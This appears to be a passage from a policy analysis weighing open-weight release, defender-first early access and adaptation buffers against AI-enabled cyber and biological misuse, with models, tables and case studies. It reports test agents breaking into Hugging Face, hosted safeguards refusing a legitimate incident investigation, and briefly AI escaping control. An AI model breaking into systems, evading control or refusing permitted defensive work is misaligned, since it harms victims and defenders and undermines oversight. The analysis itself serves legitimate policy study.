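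Substitutes could also become scarcer. In Shen (2026), *China weighs open-weight AI’s security risks against national tech innovation strategy*, the researcher Mark Witzke suggested that China might find models with Mythos-like abilities too dangerous to release openly. China's draft export rules and DeepSeek's conditions for publishing weights have since made that more plausible.

At the other extreme, if a hostile state already has an equally good system, withholding the AI model does not reduce that state's abilities but still deprives defenders. In Commey's model, release is then better if the yearly gain to defenders and other users, minus the extra harm from casual attackers, exceeds the discount rate ρ times the permanent loss from being unable to recall the weights. With a discount rate of 35% and a permanent loss of 10, the net gain would have to exceed 3.5 a year.

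### When a head start for defenders works

A defender-first window works only if the selected defenders put protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. Let μ be the rate at which defenders deploy protection, λ_S the rate at which sophisticated adversaries find a substitute, and τ the length of the window in years. The chance of success is

μ / (μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ))

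The first factor is the chance that defenders would finish before adversaries if there were no time limit. The second is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes.

With μ = 2.5, λ_S = 0.95 and a window of one year, the first factor is 2.5 / 3.45, or about 0.72, and the second is about 0.97, so the chance of success is about 70%. If defenders are slow (μ = 0.5) and adversaries are fast (λ_S = 4), the factors are about 0.11 and 0.99, and the chance falls to about 11%.

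| Defenders' average time to deploy | Adversaries' average time to a substitute | Three-month window | One-year window | No deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 13 months | 42% | 70% | 72% |
| 5 months | 6.5 months | 38% | 57% | 58% |
| 2 years | 3 months | 8% | 11% | 11% |

The middle row uses the six-to-seven-month gap Epoch AI measured between open and closed models in cybersecurity. This is only a rough guide, because a particular adversary may need more or less time than the gap between release dates.

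In the last row, more time helps very little, and the defenders would do better to speed up their repairs. Commey therefore recommends tying the public release to results, such as tested patches and the number of important systems covered, instead of a date. The formula describes a single representative deployment, so even if selected companies finish in time, a small hospital that uses other software may be no safer.

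### Which release policy does best

Commey compares four policies by adding up their benefits and harms over time. The comparison includes privacy, competition and local control as well as security. To see how much the assumptions matter, Commey varied 13 of them together and found the best policy at 2,048 combinations:

| Policy | Share of combinations in which it did best |
|---|---|
| Open weights with safeguards, released at once | 43.6% |
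| Defender-first window, then open weights with safeguards | 31.3% |
| Controlled access only | 18.3% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions, released at once | 6.8% |

These shares depend on the range Commey chose for each assumption, so they are not the chances that each policy is right. Commey spread the combinations evenly across those ranges without claiming that they were equally likely. If casual misuse is rare in reality, the combinations in which it is common are irrelevant. Controlled access did best in 2.5% of the combinations in the lowest quarter of the range for casual misuse, but in 38.2% of those in the highest quarter.

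The choice of ranges also changes the totals. Controlled access did best in only 7.7% of cases with narrower ranges, but in 32.3% with wider ones, almost level with safeguarded open weights at 33.4%. An advocate of either policy could therefore get a more favorable figure by choosing different ranges.

Safeguards can help even though a skilled user can remove them, because many casual attackers will not bother to. Commey's baseline assumes that safeguards prevent 62% of casual misuse and reduce the model's usefulness to defenders by 13%. With those figures, minimal restrictions did worst of the four policies. The best was a defender-first window of 1.72 years, which did only slightly better than releasing safeguarded weights at once. But Commey did not allow windows longer than two years, so the exact length means little.

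In the model, the case for release is stronger when sophisticated adversaries get a substitute sooner. But control still does better with an immediate substitute if casual misuse or the permanent loss is severe, and large wider benefits from openness make release better even if adversaries never find one. The value someone places on those benefits changes the result at least as much as adversaries' speed does.

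### Why equal access may favour attackers

Commey's model treats protection as a single step, but *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) divides it into several. A defender has to find a flaw, write, test and ship a patch, and then wait for users to install it. An attacker only has to find the flaw and build an exploit, and can sometimes learn about a flaw from the patch. A better model speeds up both sides, but it cannot make users install updates faster.

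The model runs for 48 rounds of a week each. At every step, a player has a fixed chance of success per round that depends on the AI it uses. If the chance is 0.25, for example, the step takes four weeks on average. The estimates for each model imply these average times for a single flaw, leaving aside what attackers learn from patches:

| AI model in use | Weeks until the attack is ready | Weeks until the patch ships |
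|---|---|---|
| Both sides use GPT-4o | 39 | 35 |
| Both sides use Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 13 |
| Both sides use Claude Mythos Preview | 7 | 10 |
| Defender uses Mythos Preview, attacker uses Opus 4.6 | 12 | 10 |

The patch then takes another nine weeks to reach everyone, a figure based on how long software companies take to fix known flaws. The attacker usually has a working attack before the patch ships if both sides get Mythos Preview, but the patch usually comes first if only the defender gets it.

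Landolt and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends mainly on the capability gap between attacker and defender, and little on the level they share. When both sides move from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, attack frequency rises from 0.27 to 0.34, while the defender's total score barely changes, from −13.79 to −13.22. If the defender has Mythos Preview but the attacker stays on Opus 4.6, the defender's score improves to −9.47 and attack frequency falls to 0.26. Withholding the new model from everyone would not create this gap.

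With two flaws, the best policy is to give defenders access to Mythos Preview 24 weeks before attackers. Compared with immediate public release, this raises the defender's score by 3.48 and cuts the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27. With one flaw, the best window is about 12 weeks. The length depends on the assumed penalty for delay, but some early access did best at every penalty the researchers examined.

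The capability estimates are the weakest part of this result. Nobody has measured a model's weekly chance of completing each step, so the researchers had the language model GPT-5.1 estimate it from test results and developers' reports, in five roles such as malware analyst and compliance officer. To test the result, they redrew the estimates at random 150 times for each of four successive releases, and early access did best in 80% to 95% of the draws. But they varied each estimate only by about as much as the five roles had disagreed, so the test would miss any mistake the roles shared, and they are likely to share mistakes because one model played them all.

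The estimates also affect the central claim about equal access. By the averages above, the defender was slightly faster than the attacker when both used GPT-4o, and the attacker was faster only with later models. Part of the attacker's advantage therefore comes from GPT-5.1's estimate that Mythos Preview improved attacks more than repairs. If that estimate is wrong, sharing the model would be less dangerous.

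Finally, this model assumes that the attacker cannot get a substitute during the window. At Commey's baseline rate, an adversary would have about a 35% chance of finding one within 24 weeks. The two models are best used together, since a gap protects defenders only until attackers find a substitute.

### Early access to Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic tried giving defenders a head start. It withheld Mythos Preview from the public and gave selected organisations early access so that they could find flaws in their software. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that it found in its Firefox 150 browser with an early version of the model. An earlier search with Opus 4.6 had led to 22 fixes, according to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*.

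Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Attackers usually need to combine even high-severity flaws to take over Firefox, because the browser has several layers of protection. The new model accounts for only part of the twelvefold increase. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that its engineers had also become much better at directing the models and filtering out false reports. They had already used publicly available models to find serious flaws.

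Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025, and more than 100 people contributed code. A volunteer project with two maintainers could not have done this much work, even with the same model. Firefox still had flaws afterwards, as GLM 5.3's working attacks in a later Epoch AI test showed.

Mozilla is optimistic about the long run. It argues that attackers used to benefit because they could spend months of expert work looking for one flaw that automatic tools had missed. If AI makes every flaw easy to find, defenders can find them all too, because a program like Firefox contains only a finite number. Mozilla admits that this depends on people still being able to understand the code. If AI writes software that nobody understands, new flaws could appear as fast as people remove old ones.

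*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) offers a broader test, using all publicly disclosed software flaws to study Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave large American technology companies early access. Companies with access more than doubled their disclosures relative to Chinese and Russian technology companies without it, and they fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. Independent researchers, who earn rewards for reporting flaws, found about half as many in these companies' software and turned to other companies' software. Some of the benefit may therefore have reached companies outside the programme.

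Mosk found no evidence that attackers exploited the additional flaws. The number of flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure did not change, but it fell by about two-thirds as a share of all disclosed flaws. For example, if a company goes from disclosing 100 flaws a year to disclosing 300, and attackers exploit three each year, the share falls by two-thirds but users suffer just as many attacks. Early access clearly helped these companies find flaws, but it is less clear that it has made their users safer so far. The comparison could also be misleading if Chinese and Russian companies changed how they disclose flaws for other reasons.

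The programme left other defenders waiting, and its restrictions made software more secure in some countries than in others. A foreign hospital using foreign software gained little. In Commey's terms, a narrow programme delays the defenders who are slowest to find substitutes.

### Hugging Face's investigation

Hugging Face was not among the favoured users when it needed help investigating a break-in by OpenAI's test agents. In July 2026, after the break-in, its staff had to reconstruct what the agents had done from more than 17,000 recorded events. They first tried using leading models through commercial services. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the services' safeguards blocked the requests because the evidence contained real attack material and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

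After the hosted services turned them away, the defenders ran Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.2 on their own machines. The analysis took hours, and they said it would normally take days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen passwords and other evidence inside the company.

The episode gives only limited support to the case for publishing the strongest models. GLM-5.2 was good enough for the work despite being several months behind the frontier. The agents that broke in ran mainly on an unreleased OpenAI research model with reduced safeguards, so publishing or withholding another company's weights would not have stopped them. Nobody has compared GLM-5.2 with the blocked models on the same evidence, or measured how often hosted services refuse such work. Hugging Face itself said the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

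Hosted services could reduce the problem without publishing anything. Commey suggests an emergency mode for responders whose identity the provider has checked, with detailed records and a later review. Critical organisations could also install a tested model on their own machines in advance. In Hall's article, the Cambridge researcher Hanna Foerster says some companies already give defensive researchers special access, but academics who study attacks find it much harder to get.

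*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) notes that defenders who run open weights have to pay for maintenance and checking as well as chips. A cheap model that reports many imaginary flaws can cost more overall than an expensive one that reports few. According to the paper, open models are more useful for parts of the job, such as sorting reports, drafting patches or examining private code.

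Neither Mozilla's success nor Hugging Face's investigation shows what would have happened if Mythos Preview had been public from the start. Attackers might have found the Firefox flaws first, or thousands of smaller projects might have fixed their software sooner. Finding out would require measuring how quickly attackers and defenders put the same model to use, which Commey found nobody has done.

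### Why biology may differ from software

A software company can write one patch and send it to millions of computers. Protecting people from a new disease takes much longer. Scientists have to develop and test a vaccine, factories have to make it, and people have to agree to take it. During the COVID-19 pandemic, vaccination outside trials began in Western countries about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, which was exceptionally fast.

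This delay lowers the chance that a defender-first window will succeed. If defenders need two years on average to develop and distribute a countermeasure, and adversaries need one year to find a substitute for the model, the formula gives a one-year window only about a 26% chance of success. Even unlimited time raises the chance to just 33%. A discovery also helps defenders less in biology than in software. Engineers who find a software flaw usually know what to repair, but learning that a disease could be dangerous does not provide a cure.

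Defenders have one advantage in biology that they lack in software. A biological attacker would need materials, equipment and laboratory skills that no download can provide, while a software attacker needs little more than a computer. Suppliers can also check who orders synthetic DNA. These barriers make it uncertain how much a published model would add to the danger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that biology currently favours attackers and that AI may increase their advantage, but it treats the general balance between attack and defence as an open question.

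The scale of the possible harm matters as well as its likelihood. If a release created a one in 1,000 chance of an outbreak whose harm was 1,000 times the yearly benefit to defenders, the expected harm would cancel a full year of that benefit. Commey's model can include such a loss but can't be used to estimate its size. A general-purpose model may also have software and biological abilities in the same weights, so a developer that publishes it to help software engineers would publish the biological abilities too, unless it managed to remove them first. Chinese developers' attempts to remove cyberattack abilities suggest that removal reduces the risk without eliminating it.

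### Using the delay to adapt

If dangerous abilities will eventually spread, a delay is valuable mainly for what people do with the extra time. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner accepts that AI could help terrorists carry out catastrophic attacks. But she rejects the view, which she attributes to Hendrycks and colleagues, that governments should try to keep such AI from terrorists indefinitely.

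Toner's reason is that the cost of building the best model keeps rising while the cost of matching any fixed ability falls. If a model that can help a novice attack a power grid cost $100 million to train, and the cost of matching it fell by two-thirds every year, a copy would cost about $3.7 million after three years and about $400,000 after five. A government could watch the few companies able to spend $100 million, but it would have to watch a very large number of people once a copy cost $400,000. Toner compares this to a world in which bombs needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to examine anyone who owned enough soil.

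Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between the most advanced AI systems reaching a dangerous ability and that ability becoming widely available. During this time, governments could train the operators of power and water systems, build new AI abilities into common security software, and plan how to recover from a large attack. To prepare for biological attacks, they could screen DNA orders, expand disease monitoring, store protective equipment, and invest in vaccines and antivirals that work against many diseases. Toner says she is not an expert in either field and offers these only as examples. Many of these measures need no AI, so they would help even defenders who never get early access.

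*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) made a similar case for reducing the harm that a given ability causes once it has spread. People can avoid a harmful use, defend against it, or repair the damage. If a cyberattack got past a hospital's defences, for example, tested backups might still limit the harm.

The main objection is that the buffer may be too short. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* puts the gap between frontier and publicly available abilities at a few months at most, and concludes that building resilience is urgent. A few months might be enough to repair a browser or buy protective masks, but would not be enough to replace a power grid's control systems or build a vaccine factory, so work on those has to begin before the dangerous model exists.

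Toner wants to lengthen the buffer. Companies can keep new models private for a time and delay open equivalents, and better forecasts would let preparation start earlier. She therefore supports limited restrictions, though she opposes permanent ones. She also admits that adaptation could fail if several dangerous abilities arrived within a few years, or if someone found a way to make models already in circulation much more capable.

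Toner's argument applies to people who misuse AI. She is less confident that adaptation would help if AI systems escaped human control, because people have no experience of living with machines more capable than themselves. The argument also assumes that the frontier stays private long enough to give warning. If the winner published a transformative design as soon as it worked, the only time to prepare for its misuse would be while attackers found the hardware and learned to use it.
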